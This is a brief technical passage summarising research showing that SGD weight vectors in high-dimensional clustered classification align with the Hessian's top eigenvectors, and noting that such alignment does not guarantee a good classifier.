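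Alignment of the weights is distinct from alignment of the gradient. Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2023), in *Spectral Alignment of Stochastic Gradient Descent for High-Dimensional Classification Tasks*, study high-dimensional data that form one cluster per class. They prove that a one-layer network's weight vectors soon lie almost entirely in the space of the Hessian's top eigenvectors, which is close to the space spanned by the cluster centres. In this setting, the network learns by moving its weights into that space, since they start small and random and have to move towards the centres, much as in alignment from small initial weights.

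The weights themselves, not the gradient or their displacement from a minimum, align with the top eigenvectors. This alignment does not guarantee a good classifier. In a harder task that needs two layers, SGD sometimes converges to a poor solution in which the weights still align with the top eigenvectors, but those eigenvectors span fewer directions than the task requires.
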